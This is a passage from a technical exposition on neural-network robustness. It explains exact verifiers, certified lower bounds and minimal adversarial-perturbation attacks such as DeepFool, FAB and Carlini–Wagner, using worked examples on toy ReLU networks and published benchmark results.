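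The affine parts of the network are already linear equations. The program must also require some rival class to score at least as high as the original one. This constraint involves a maximum over the rivals' logits, which Tjeng and colleagues encode in a similar way, with one binary variable per rival. If a rival's highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of another class, the program can leave that rival out, because its logit can never be the highest.

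The solver minimises the margin itself. For ℓ∞, the program has one extra variable t, which must be at least as large as the absolute change in every coordinate, and the solver minimises t. For ℓ1, each coordinate has its own variable bounding its absolute change, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. The ℓ2 objective is a sum of squares, so it needs a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs. None of the three norms adds binary variables.

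### Why tight bounds help

The encoding is correct for any l and u that enclose z, even loose bounds such as −1,000 and 1,000, but tight bounds make the program much easier to solve. If l ≥ 0, the unit is on for every input under consideration, so y = z. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off, so y = 0. Only units that could be either on or off, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable, need binary variables.

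Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get bounds. It combines the largest and smallest values of a unit's inputs according to the signs of the weights. The bounds are exact for the first layer when the inputs range over a box, but they can be loose in later layers because interval arithmetic treats a layer's outputs as independent. For example, if two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes longer, so MIPVerify tries interval arithmetic first and uses linear programming only for units that still appear unstable.

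Tjeng and colleagues measured how much time these choices save when determining whether a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU units has any adversarial input within ℓ∞ distance 0.1 of an image. The full method averaged 3.5 seconds per image. Using linear programming for every bound from the start raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds over all valid images, instead of only those within 0.1, took 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with a symmetric pair −M and M, as several earlier verifiers did, took 77 minutes.

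When the margin is the objective, there is no fixed ε to limit the inputs. But any known adversarial input limits them, since the nearest one cannot be further away. A better attack finds a closer adversarial input, which tightens the limit and makes the exact problem smaller. In the two-unit network, unit 1 computes ReLU(x₁) and unit 2 computes ReLU(x₂ − 0.5). The adversarial input (3, 0) is at ℓ∞ distance 2 from (1, 0), so x₁ lies between −1 and 3 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and both units are unstable. If an attack has already found (1, 0.75), at distance 0.75, then x₁ lies between 0.25 and 1.75, and unit 1 is always on.

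### Branch and bound on the two-unit network

To avoid trying every pattern, the solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program. It allows every solution the original program allows, and more, so its minimum is a lower bound on the margin. If the binary variables in its solution are all 0 or 1, the solution is a real adversarial input. Otherwise the solver picks a unit whose variable is fractional and branches, creating one program with the unit off and another with it on. It discards a branch when the branch's lower bound is at least the distance to the closest adversarial input found so far.

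For a single unit, relaxing a replaces the bent graph of max(0, z) with a triangle, the set of points where

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper edge is the line that joins the ends of the graph at z = l and z = u. For unit 2, with z = x₂ − 0.5 between −2.5 and 1.5, the upper edge is y ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75. At the input (1, 0), the true output is zero, but the relaxation allows any output up to 0.75.

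The solver minimises the ℓ∞ distance from (1, 0) subject to 1.5 − 0.5y₁ − 4y₂ ≤ 0, where y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two units. Starting from the adversarial input at distance 2, it can proceed as follows.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Smallest distance | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed | relaxed | 0 | branches on unit 2 |
| relaxed | off | 2 | discards the branch, which is no better than (3, 0) |
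| relaxed | on | 0.629 | branches on unit 1 |
| on | on | 0.667 | records the adversarial input (1.667, 0.667) |
| off | on | 1 | discards the branch |

The margin is 2/3, as before. The search took five linear programs, one more than listing all four patterns. If the search starts from (1, 0.75) instead, unit 1 needs no branching and the first relaxation gives 0.429. Turning unit 2 off leaves no adversarial input within range, and turning it on gives 2/3, so three linear programs are enough. The saving can be much greater in a large network, because discarding a branch with k undecided units removes 2ᵏ patterns.

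In ℓ2 the same branching works with a quadratic objective and gives the margin of 0.744 found earlier.

### What MIPVerify could solve

Tjeng and colleagues computed minimum distances only for small networks, with 20 units per layer, that classify digits. Every run finished, and under ℓ∞ their verifier, MIPVerify, was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues.

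The larger networks, with up to 107,496 ReLU units, come from a different experiment, in which the solver only had to determine whether an adversarial input exists within a fixed ℓ∞ distance ε, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unperturbed or after some change of size at most ε. When some images time out, the solver gives only a lower and an upper bound on this error.

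| Network | ReLU units | Unstable units (mean) | ε | Mean time | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| MNIST, same architecture, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
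| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss near each image. Adversarial training trains the network on examples produced by an attack.

The number of unstable units and the number of rival classes that the bounds can rule out predict solving time better than the total number of units does. The total is a poor predictor because the smallest network in the table is the slowest to solve, and two networks with identical architectures differ in solving time by a factor of almost 40. For the 500-unit network, the bounds ruled out no rival classes. For the small convolutional network with certified training, they settled over 95% of the images without any branching.

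For the residual network, the largest of the networks, the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the test images, partly because the network misclassifies 73% of them without any perturbation and those images need no search. Among the images that the network classifies correctly, the solver timed out on about 1.1%.

Setting a network's small weights to zero can also make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the hidden-layer weights and 25% of the output weights in the 500-unit network, then rescaled the rest. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16% to 3%, while the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The exact answers describe the sparser network, so this helps someone choosing which network to deploy more than someone auditing an existing one.

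Exact answers also make it possible to count the vulnerable inputs that a fixed-budget attack misses. Projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient and returns to the permitted ball whenever it steps outside, gave an adversarial error of 4.11% for the first network in the table, while the true error was 4.38%. For a network of the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the attack gave 39.22%, while the true error was 48.98%. Most of the inputs it missed had margins just below ε. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that fewer starting points lead to a successful attack on such inputs, and note that a network could look robust to this attack simply because many of its margins are close to ε.

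### Reluplex and binary search

Katz and colleagues instead postpone the on/off choice. Their algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from an assignment violating some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, z and y, and lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, z). When they do, it changes one of them to match the other, which may break another constraint that then needs repair. It branches on a unit only after repairing its pair of variables five times.

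Suppose we use Reluplex to check whether the two-unit network has an adversarial input within ℓ∞ distance 0.7 of (1, 0). In outline, it could begin by raising the output of unit 2 to 0.25, which brings the score to zero. The unit's input is still −0.5, so Reluplex raises it to 0.25 to match, which puts x₂ at 0.75, over the 0.7 limit. It then lowers x₂ to 0.7 and the output of unit 2 to 0.2, and raises x₁ to 1.4 to keep the score at zero. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found a point on the decision boundary, (1.4, 0.7), without deciding in advance which units are on.

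Repairs alone often cannot prove that no adversarial input exists, so the algorithm has to branch. It tightens bounds as it goes, and Katz and colleagues often found that after it had branched on about 10% of the units, all the others were stable. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours altogether and timed out on the other four.

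In a separate test, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries within 93 seconds, whereas Gurobi solved three and timed out on the other five after four hours. MIPVerify, which also uses Gurobi, later outperformed Reluplex on digit classifiers. The problems differ, but the bounds probably explain much of the reversal. Katz and colleagues noticed that Gurobi was quick whenever it could avoid branching, and MIPVerify's preparation removes much of the branching before the solver starts.

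Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors the rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers, so its proofs are slightly weaker than mathematical proofs.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues parallelize the binary search for the margin by running k queries at different values of ε at once. On the two-unit network, with k = 3 and a known adversarial input at distance 2, the first queries could be at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the query at 1 finishes first and finds an adversarial input, the algorithm stops the query at 1.5, which is no longer needed, and can start another below 1. Running queries in parallel helps because solving times are hard to predict, and a single slow query would otherwise hold up the whole search. The method works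 with any complete verifier, so it can use faster ones as they appear.

Bosman and colleagues used this search on 12 fully connected MNIST networks that are common in verification research. For 11 of them, the margins were consistent with a log-normal distribution, and they found no significant difference between training and test images. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, complete verification took too much computation to give reliable distributions for the convolutional networks they tried. Those experiments used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs branch and bound on GPUs and won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2023. Bosman and colleagues conclude that verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

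### Growing a ball with GeoCert

Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert algorithm moves outward from one activation region to the next, without binary variables or a series of queries. They compared it with a mixed-integer solver on 128 images, using small networks that tell ones from sevens, and both methods returned the same average distances. For a network with 40 hidden units, the solver took 0.7 seconds per image in ℓ∞ and 5.8 seconds in ℓ2, while GeoCert took 4.0 and 21.9 seconds. On a set of MNIST images, GeoCert's exact ℓ2 distances averaged 31.6% less than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the attack overestimated the average margin by almost half.

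With plain distances, GeoCert must visit every activation region that comes closer to the input than the margin. It can skip some of them by using an upper limit L on how fast the score changes per unit of distance, called a Lipschitz constant. If a point p on a border between regions has score f(p), the decision boundary is at least f(p)/L beyond it. GeoCert can therefore rank a border by the smallest value, over its points, of

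distance from the input to p + f(p)/L.

In the two-unit network, L = √16.25 ≈ 4.031. At the border x₂ = 0.5, distance alone gives a lower bound of 0.5. Adding the extra term raises the bound to 0.744, the exact ℓ2 margin, but GeoCert still has to enter the next region to confirm that the decision boundary is there. The bound is exact because the score falls at the maximum rate along the rest of the shortest path. In larger networks, L is usually an overestimate, and the extra term raises the bound by less.

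### Lower bounds from an unfinished search

A solver with the margin as its objective gives bounds on the margin even if it runs out of time. The smallest bound among its open branches is a certified lower bound, and the distance to the closest adversarial input found so far is an upper bound. If the search on the two-unit network had stopped after branching on unit 2, it would have shown that the ℓ∞ margin is between 0.629 and 2. If a query at a fixed ε times out, however, we don't learn whether an adversarial input exists within ε.

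This difference affects a second comparison by Jordan and colleagues. They gave GeoCert and the mixed-integer solver 300 seconds per image on a network too large for either to finish. On five randomly chosen images, GeoCert's lower bounds ranged from 1.36 to 2.50, and the solver's were all either 1 or 2. But the solver was only allowed to test ε = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported a bound of 2.5 even if it could have proved one. The result shows the advantage of a bound that grows continuously, but it is weaker evidence of how a mixed-integer solver would do with the margin as its objective.

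A complete verifier that runs out of time can also do worse than an incomplete verifier that does no search. On the 500-unit network, MIPVerify reached its time limit on 372 images that an earlier incomplete verifier had certified as robust.

### Lower bounds without search

The simplest certified bound is the score divided by a Lipschitz constant, which gave 0.248 for the two-unit network. For deeper networks, Szegedy and colleagues multiplied together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. The product is a valid Lipschitz constant, but it is usually far too large because a network can reach it only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. On a four-layer digit classifier with 1,024 units per layer, Weng and colleagues found that this method certified an average ℓ∞ distance of only 0.00001.

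Their algorithm Fast-Lip uses only the slopes near the input. If L is a Lipschitz constant within distance ε of the input, the margin is at least the smaller of f(x)/L and ε. Within ℓ2 distance 0.5 of (1, 0), unit 2 stays off and the slope is 0.5, so f(x)/L is 2 and the certified bound is ε, which is 0.5. A slightly larger ε includes the steep region, which raises L to 4.031 and lowers the bound back to 0.248.

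Fast-Lin, their other algorithm, bounds the score itself by enclosing each unstable unit between two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the same as in the solver's triangle. Replacing each unit with a straight line gives an affine lower bound on the whole network, and the closed form for affine classifiers gives the minimum of that bound over a ball without any search. In a deep network, Fast-Lin computes l and u in the same way, one layer at a time.

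Take ℓ2 distance 0.7 in the two-unit network. Unit 1 is always on, and the input of unit 2 lies between −1.2 and 0.2, so its output is at most (x₂ + 0.7)/7. The score therefore satisfies

f ≥ 1.5 − 0.5x₁ − (4/7)(x₂ + 0.7).

The right-hand side is 0.6 at (1, 0), and within distance 0.7 it can fall by at most 0.7 × √(0.5² + (4/7)²) ≈ 0.53. It stays positive, so there is no adversarial input within 0.7. Repeating the calculation for other distances certifies distances up to about 0.718, close to the exact margin of 0.744.

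The gap is wider on real networks. Weng and colleagues (2018) reported the following ℓ∞ results, averaged over 100 images with randomly chosen target classes. The exact values come from Reluplex, and the attack values come from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Network | Fast-Lin lower bound | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 20 units each | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 20 units each | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
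| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0082 | – | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0013 | – | 0.0218 |

For the smallest network, Fast-Lin took 3 milliseconds per image and Reluplex took 38 seconds. With one more layer of 20 units, Fast-Lin took 6 milliseconds and Reluplex took 11.6 hours. On both networks, the attack's distance was much closer to the exact distance than the certified lower bound was. On the two larger networks, the attack's distance was about 16 times the certified lower bound, and the exact distance, which lies between them, was not available.

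Solving the relaxed program more thoroughly would not have closed the gap. On the smallest network, computing every unit's bounds by linear programming raised the ℓ∞ lower bound only from 0.0309 to 0.0319, still less than half the exact value. Most of the gap comes from replacing the units with straight-edged regions, and branching removes it. α,β-CROWN combines branching with similar fast bounds, so the 2018 figures may not be the limit of what later verifiers can certify.

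Weng and colleagues also report CLEVER, a score from earlier work that comes closer to the exact distances, averaging 0.0428 on the smallest network and 0.0793 on the four-layer one. CLEVER uses the same formula as Fast-Lip, but it estimates the Lipschitz constant by computing gradients at randomly sampled points near the input and extrapolating statistically to the largest value. This makes it practical for large ImageNet networks, but it is only an estimate, because the samples may miss the steepest region.

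A lower bound estimated from sampled gradients can exceed the true margin even with two units. Unit 2 is on in only 13% of the disc of ℓ2 radius 0.8 around (1, 0), so ten random points all miss that region about a quarter of the time. Every sampled gradient then has length 0.5, although the length reaches 4.031 where unit 2 is on. The estimated lower bound is therefore 0.8, above the true margin of 0.744.

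## DeepFool: replacing the decision boundary by a plane

Exact solvers cannot handle large networks, but the DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues quickly estimates the minimal perturbation. It treats the network as affine around the current point, uses the closed form for affine classifiers to step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. Several more accurate attacks build on DeepFool.

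### The algorithm

Let c be the class of the original input x₀. At each point xᵢ, starting from x₀, DeepFool does the following.

1. For every other class k, it computes the score difference fₖ(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ) and the gradient of that difference, wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_c(xᵢ). Together they define a plane, which is where the classes would tie if the network were affine.
2. It computes the distance to each plane with the affine formula and picks the class l whose plane is nearest.
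3. It steps straight to that plane:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (|f_l(xᵢ) − f_c(xᵢ)| / ‖w_l‖₂²) · w_l.

4. If the network still answers c at xᵢ₊₁, it returns to the first step.

The steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02.

With two classes and a single input coordinate, the update is x − f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding a root. Like Newton's method, DeepFool usually needs few steps. Suppose the gradient of f has length at least ζ near the input and changes by at most β per unit of distance. After a step of length s, |f| is at most βs²/2, the largest possible error of the affine approximation, so the next step is at most βs²/(2ζ) long. If the first step is short enough, the later ones shrink very quickly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use this argument to prove that DeepFool converges to the boundary under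 such conditions, although the threshold in their proposition compares a distance with a squared distance and can't be quite right. The argument also doesn't show that the point DeepFool reaches is the nearest one on the boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy method doesn't guarantee this.

Each step takes one forward pass and one gradient per class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough, or at most about 30 gradients for ten classes. On a small convolutional digit classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's ℓ2 norm and took 0.11 seconds to compute, compared with 25% and more than 4 seconds for the method of Szegedy and colleagues. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the two methods' perturbations were almost equal in size (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds instead of more than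 50.

They also compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the training loss. Its ℓ2 perturbations were five times as large on the digit classifier. That comparison flatters DeepFool, because they used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and because a method that changes every pixel equally suits ℓ∞ better than ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the ratio was 2.6. (For ℓ∞, DeepFool uses the ℓ∞ version of the affine formula.)

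### The wrong stretch and the wrong point

On the two-unit network, DeepFool takes one affine step from (1, 0) to (3, 0) and stops. It returns a distance of 2 (2.04 with the overshoot), about 2.7 times the true margin of 0.744. The estimate is too large because the second unit is off at the input and so has no effect on the gradient. In ℓ∞, DeepFool reaches the same point, and the distance it returns is three times the true margin.

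In this example, DeepFool reaches (3, 0), the nearest point to x₀ on that stretch of the boundary, but another stretch is closer. Even when DeepFool reaches the closest stretch, it can miss the closest point on it. Each step depends only on the current point, so from the second step onwards DeepFool minimises the distance from xᵢ, while the margin is measured from x₀. It also stops at the first misclassified point, which may be well past the boundary.

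A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this. Let

g(x₁, x₂) = 3 − x₁ − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 1),

and take the input (0, 0), where the gradient is (−1, −1). DeepFool steps to (1.5, 1.5). The unit is on there and g = −0.5, so the class has changed and DeepFool stops, at distance 2.121. The boundary in that region is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, and its nearest point to the input is (1.6, 0.8), at distance 1.789.

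Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for both signs of a misplaced endpoint on CIFAR-10 networks. Most of DeepFool's perturbations could be shortened to about 90% of their length and still change the network's answer. They also measured the angle between each perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be zero for a minimal perturbation if the boundary is smooth. The average cosine of this angle was 0.89 for a small network, but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, which are larger. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, so these perturbations were almost parallel to the boundary where they met it.

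### SuperDeepFool: turning the perturbation towards the perpendicular

SuperDeepFool, the attack that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, adds one operation. After DeepFool has found a misclassified point x̃, the attack computes the gradient w of the score difference there and replaces x̃ by

x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w.

The projection keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w, and so perpendicular to the boundary near x̃. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the class, DeepFool runs again from the new point, and another projection follows. Finally, a line search between x₀ and the result removes any overshoot.

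On the one-unit network, w is (−2, −1) at DeepFool's endpoint, and the projection moves that endpoint from (1.5, 1.5) to (1.8, 0.9).

| Method | Endpoint | ℓ2 distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (without the 2% overshoot) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.121 |
| DeepFool and a line search | (1.333, 1.333) | 1.886 |
| DeepFool and one projection | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.012 |
| DeepFool, one projection and a line search | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.789 (exact) |

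The line search corrects the perturbation's length and the projection corrects its direction, so neither alone finds the nearest point. Repeating the projection without DeepFool steps in between would not work reliably, because each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to w, and the perturbation can shrink to nothing. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations had a median size of 0.15 and took 14 gradient computations. Applying three projections after every DeepFool step reduced the median to 0.14 with 26 gradient computations, and applying one projection after each full run of DeepFool reduced it to 0.10 with 32.

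Results on other networks were similar or better. For a standard ImageNet network, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09, while the number of gradients rose from 23 to 37. For an adversarially trained one, the median fell from 1.36 to 0.80, and the number of gradients rose from 34 to 49. A line search alone shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15–19% on four CIFAR-10 networks. On the standard WRN-28-10, one of the four, it shortened them from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09, so most of the excess length there came from the direction of DeepFool's perturbations. (Another comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gives DeepFool 0.26 on the same architecture, so the exact ratio is uncertain.) With SuperDeepFool, the average cosine rose to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, which is much closer to 1 but suggests that many of the perturbations were still not minimal.

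The projection cannot correct the result if DeepFool has reached a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. On the two-unit network, the perturbation (2, 0) is already perpendicular to the boundary at (3, 0), so SuperDeepFool also returns a distance of 2.

SuperDeepFool can also fail where a ReLU network's boundary has a corner. From (4, 1), DeepFool takes two steps and ends at (3, 0.385), at distance 1.174. The nearest boundary point is the corner (3, 0.5), at distance 1.118, where two straight pieces meet. The minimal perturbation is perpendicular to neither piece, so SuperDeepFool alternates between them. It projects to (3, 1), finds the boundary again at (2.938, 0.508), projects to (3.923, 0.385), and returns to (3, 0.385). The best point in this cycle is at distance 1.170, so the error is small, but the attack would never stop without an iteration limit.

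### FAB: following the boundary back towards the input

Croce and Hein correct the wrong point in a different way. Their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, linearises the network at the current point and picks the nearest plane, as DeepFool does. It then finds two points on that plane, P(xᵢ), the nearest to the current point, and P(x₀), the nearest to the original input, and moves to a weighted average of them:

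xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)·P(xᵢ) + α·P(x₀), with α = dᵢ / (dᵢ + d₀),

where dᵢ and d₀ are the distances of xᵢ and x₀ from the plane. In most of the experiments α could not exceed 0.1, and FAB lengthened both projections by 5% to help it cross the boundary. The pull towards P(x₀) is weak when xᵢ is close to the boundary, because the plane is a good approximation near xᵢ and may be a poor one further away.

Both projections stay inside the box of valid inputs. DeepFool, as Croce and Hein describe it, projects first and then clips each coordinate to the permitted range, which can leave the point short of the plane. For example, suppose the plane is x₁ + x₂ = 1.8 and the current point is (0.9, 0.5), with inputs between 0 and 1. The ordinary projection is (1.1, 0.7), which clipping changes to (1, 0.7), and these coordinates sum to only 1.7. FAB's projection is (1, 0.8), which is valid and lies on the plane.

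When FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards x₀ and continues from there. It follows the boundary while getting closer to x₀, and keeps the closest misclassified point found so far. A final search along the segment from that point to x₀ removes most of the remaining overshoot with three forward passes. FAB can also restart from a random point, usually half as far from x₀ as the best adversarial input so far.

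Restarts can bring FAB to a different part of the boundary. On the two-unit network, its first run from (1, 0) never changes x₂ and ends at distance 2, like DeepFool. Each restart begins at a random point on a circle of radius about 1 around the input. A third of the circle lies above x₂ = 0.5, where the second unit is on, and from there FAB converges to the true margin of 0.744. The chance that ten random restarts all miss this part is less than 2%.

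But random restarts work so well here only because the input has two coordinates. If the same network had 782 more inputs that it ignored, it would have 784, as many as an MNIST image has pixels. A random point at distance 1 would then typically change x₂ by about 0.04, and the chance of a change above 0.5 would be less than 10⁻⁴⁸. Trained networks respond to many directions, so restarts can still help, but they don't search systematically for the nearest stretch of the boundary.

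Croce and Hein compared the average ℓ2 sizes of successful perturbations from four attacks. The Linear Region Attack is an earlier, slower attack of theirs.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Linear Region Attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, adversarial training in ℓ2 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
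| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training in ℓ2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The largest difference is on the digit classifier adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. For ℓ2 perturbations up to size 2, DeepFool left its accuracy at 91.6%, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts at 57.8%, and FAB at 15.6% with one run and 0.2% with 100. The network would therefore look robust if tested only with DeepFool, even though almost every image has an adversarial input within that distance.

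FAB was not always the strongest attack. On the same classifier under ℓ∞, with perturbations up to 0.35, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 13.8% and FAB only to 23.8%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer classes, projected gradient descent was the best attack in 13 of 15 ℓ∞ comparisons and 14 of 15 ℓ2 comparisons, though average accuracies differed by less than two percentage points. FAB also needs much more computation than DeepFool. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 iterations with 100 restarts take about 30,000 passes per image. The backward pass computes a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Croce and Hein therefore provide another version that linearises only the boundary with one chosen class at a time.

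Linearising the logits also makes the method insensitive to their scale. As in the affine case, multiplying every logit by a million moves neither the decision boundary nor the plane. Projected gradient descent usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy training loss, and this gradient rounds to zero when the logits are very large. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients fail to lead to adversarial inputs that exist nearby. Croce and Hein found an example in a published defence for CIFAR-10. At ℓ∞ distance 8/255, projected gradient descent left the defence's accuracy at 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9%, and a better step size lowered it further to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% without any adjustment. FAB still needs a nonzero gradient, and rescaling the logits cannot provide one where the relevant units are off.

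### When the gradient's direction is reliable

None of these attacks comes with a bound on its error for a particular input. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) proves one for a simpler method. From the input x, follow the direction of the gradient at x in a straight line until the score first reaches zero, and call the distance t. Like any attack's result, t is at least the true ℓ2 margin d. If x is close enough to the boundary, then also

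t ≤ 2 cos(α) · d,

for any chosen angle α below 45 degrees, where a different α may require x to be closer. The factor lies between √2 and 2.

The proof assumes that the gradient at x is within an angle α of the perpendicular to the boundary at p, the boundary point closest to x. It also assumes that the boundary near p stays within βd of its tangent plane, where β = cos 2α. The line from x is then certain to have crossed the boundary by a depth of (1 + β)d. Since the line is tilted by at most α, its length to that depth is at most (1 + β)d / cos α, which equals 2 cos(α)·d because 1 + cos 2α = 2 cos² α. The factor 2 cos α never falls below √2 only because the theorem sets β = cos 2α. Very close to a smooth boundary, both α and β can be small, and (1 + β)/cos α approaches 1.

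How close x has to be depends on how quickly the gradient turns. For a factor of 1.461, the bounds of Brau and colleagues guarantee a radius of about

0.135 × (smallest gradient length) / (largest second derivative),

with both quantities taken over a neighbourhood of the boundary in which every input has a unique nearest boundary point. For an affine classifier the second derivative is zero and the radius is infinite.

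The theorem assumes that the score is infinitely differentiable, that the boundary is bounded, and that the gradient is never zero on the boundary. Brau and colleagues justify the second assumption by changing the network far from all the data, which seems harmless. Smoothness is a more serious assumption for ReLU networks. On the two-unit network, the straight line from (2.9, 0.49) reaches the boundary at distance 0.1, while the true margin is 0.022. From (2.99, 0.499), ten times closer to the corner at (3, 0.5), the distances are 0.01 and 0.0022. The ratio is 4.5 at both points, so no radius around this boundary is small enough for the theorem's bound to hold.

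Brau and colleagues suggest treating such a network as an approximation of a smooth one. If we replace ReLU(z) with the smooth function s·log(1 + e^(z/s)), which rounds off the bend over a width of about s, the guarantee holds again. But the largest second derivative is then about 1/s and the smallest gradient length near the boundary is about 0.5, so the guaranteed radius is only about 0.07s, or 0.0007 for s = 0.01.

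If the radius σ were known, the theorem would give a certificate that takes little computation. Since d ≤ t, any input with t < σ is within the radius, and no perturbation smaller than t/1.461 could change its class. But σ is very hard to compute for a deep network because it depends on extreme values over the whole boundary, so Brau and colleagues estimate it from data. They compute t and a reference distance for a random 60% of the test images, and their estimate is the smallest reference distance at which t exceeds 1.461 times the reference.

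This estimate can be too large for two reasons. First, an image outside the sample may violate the bound at a smaller distance. Second, the reference distances come from a slow attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's, so they may exceed the true margins and make t look more accurate than it is.

| Dataset | Estimated radius | Mean reference distance | Mean t | Mean DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
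| MNIST | 0.59 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.58 | 2.62 | 3.67 | 3.14 |

Brau and colleagues then tested the estimate by running four attacks on every image with a limit of t/1.461. No attack should succeed on images within the estimated radius. None did on MNIST or GTSRB, but one image violated the bound on Fashion-MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. These failures were rare, but they mean that the estimate doesn't prove robustness.

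The estimated radius is also less than half the mean reference distance on every dataset, and about a fifth of it on Fashion-MNIST, so the bound does not apply to a typical image. Further from the boundary, the gradient at the input may point in a very different direction from the perpendicular at the nearest boundary point. On the two-unit network, the two directions differ by 83 degrees at (1, 0), far more than the theorem's limit of 45 degrees.

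At these distances DeepFool is often more accurate than the straight line, because it recomputes the gradient as it moves. Its average estimate was lower than the straight line's on three of the four datasets, but still 20–47% above the reference distance across all four. Brau and colleagues know of no bound on its error for an individual input.

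## The Carlini–Wagner attack: minimising size and classification score together

DeepFool and FAB approximate the decision boundary by a plane. The attacks in this section keep the network as it is and replace the constraint that the class must change with a penalty for leaving it unchanged. They minimise the sum of this penalty and the size of the perturbation. Gradient descent can lower this sum on a network of any size, but it may stop at a local minimum.

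### From a constraint to a penalty

The first attack of this kind came from Szegedy and colleagues. For a target class l they minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1,

where the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to l. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients and has a version that keeps each coordinate within a given range. The attack usually goes by the optimiser's name. A line search repeats the minimisation for different values of c.

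Since c multiplies the size here, a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. The smallest perturbation therefore comes from the largest c whose solution the network classifies as l, although Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum such c. Later attacks multiply the penalty by c instead, as does the rest of this section.

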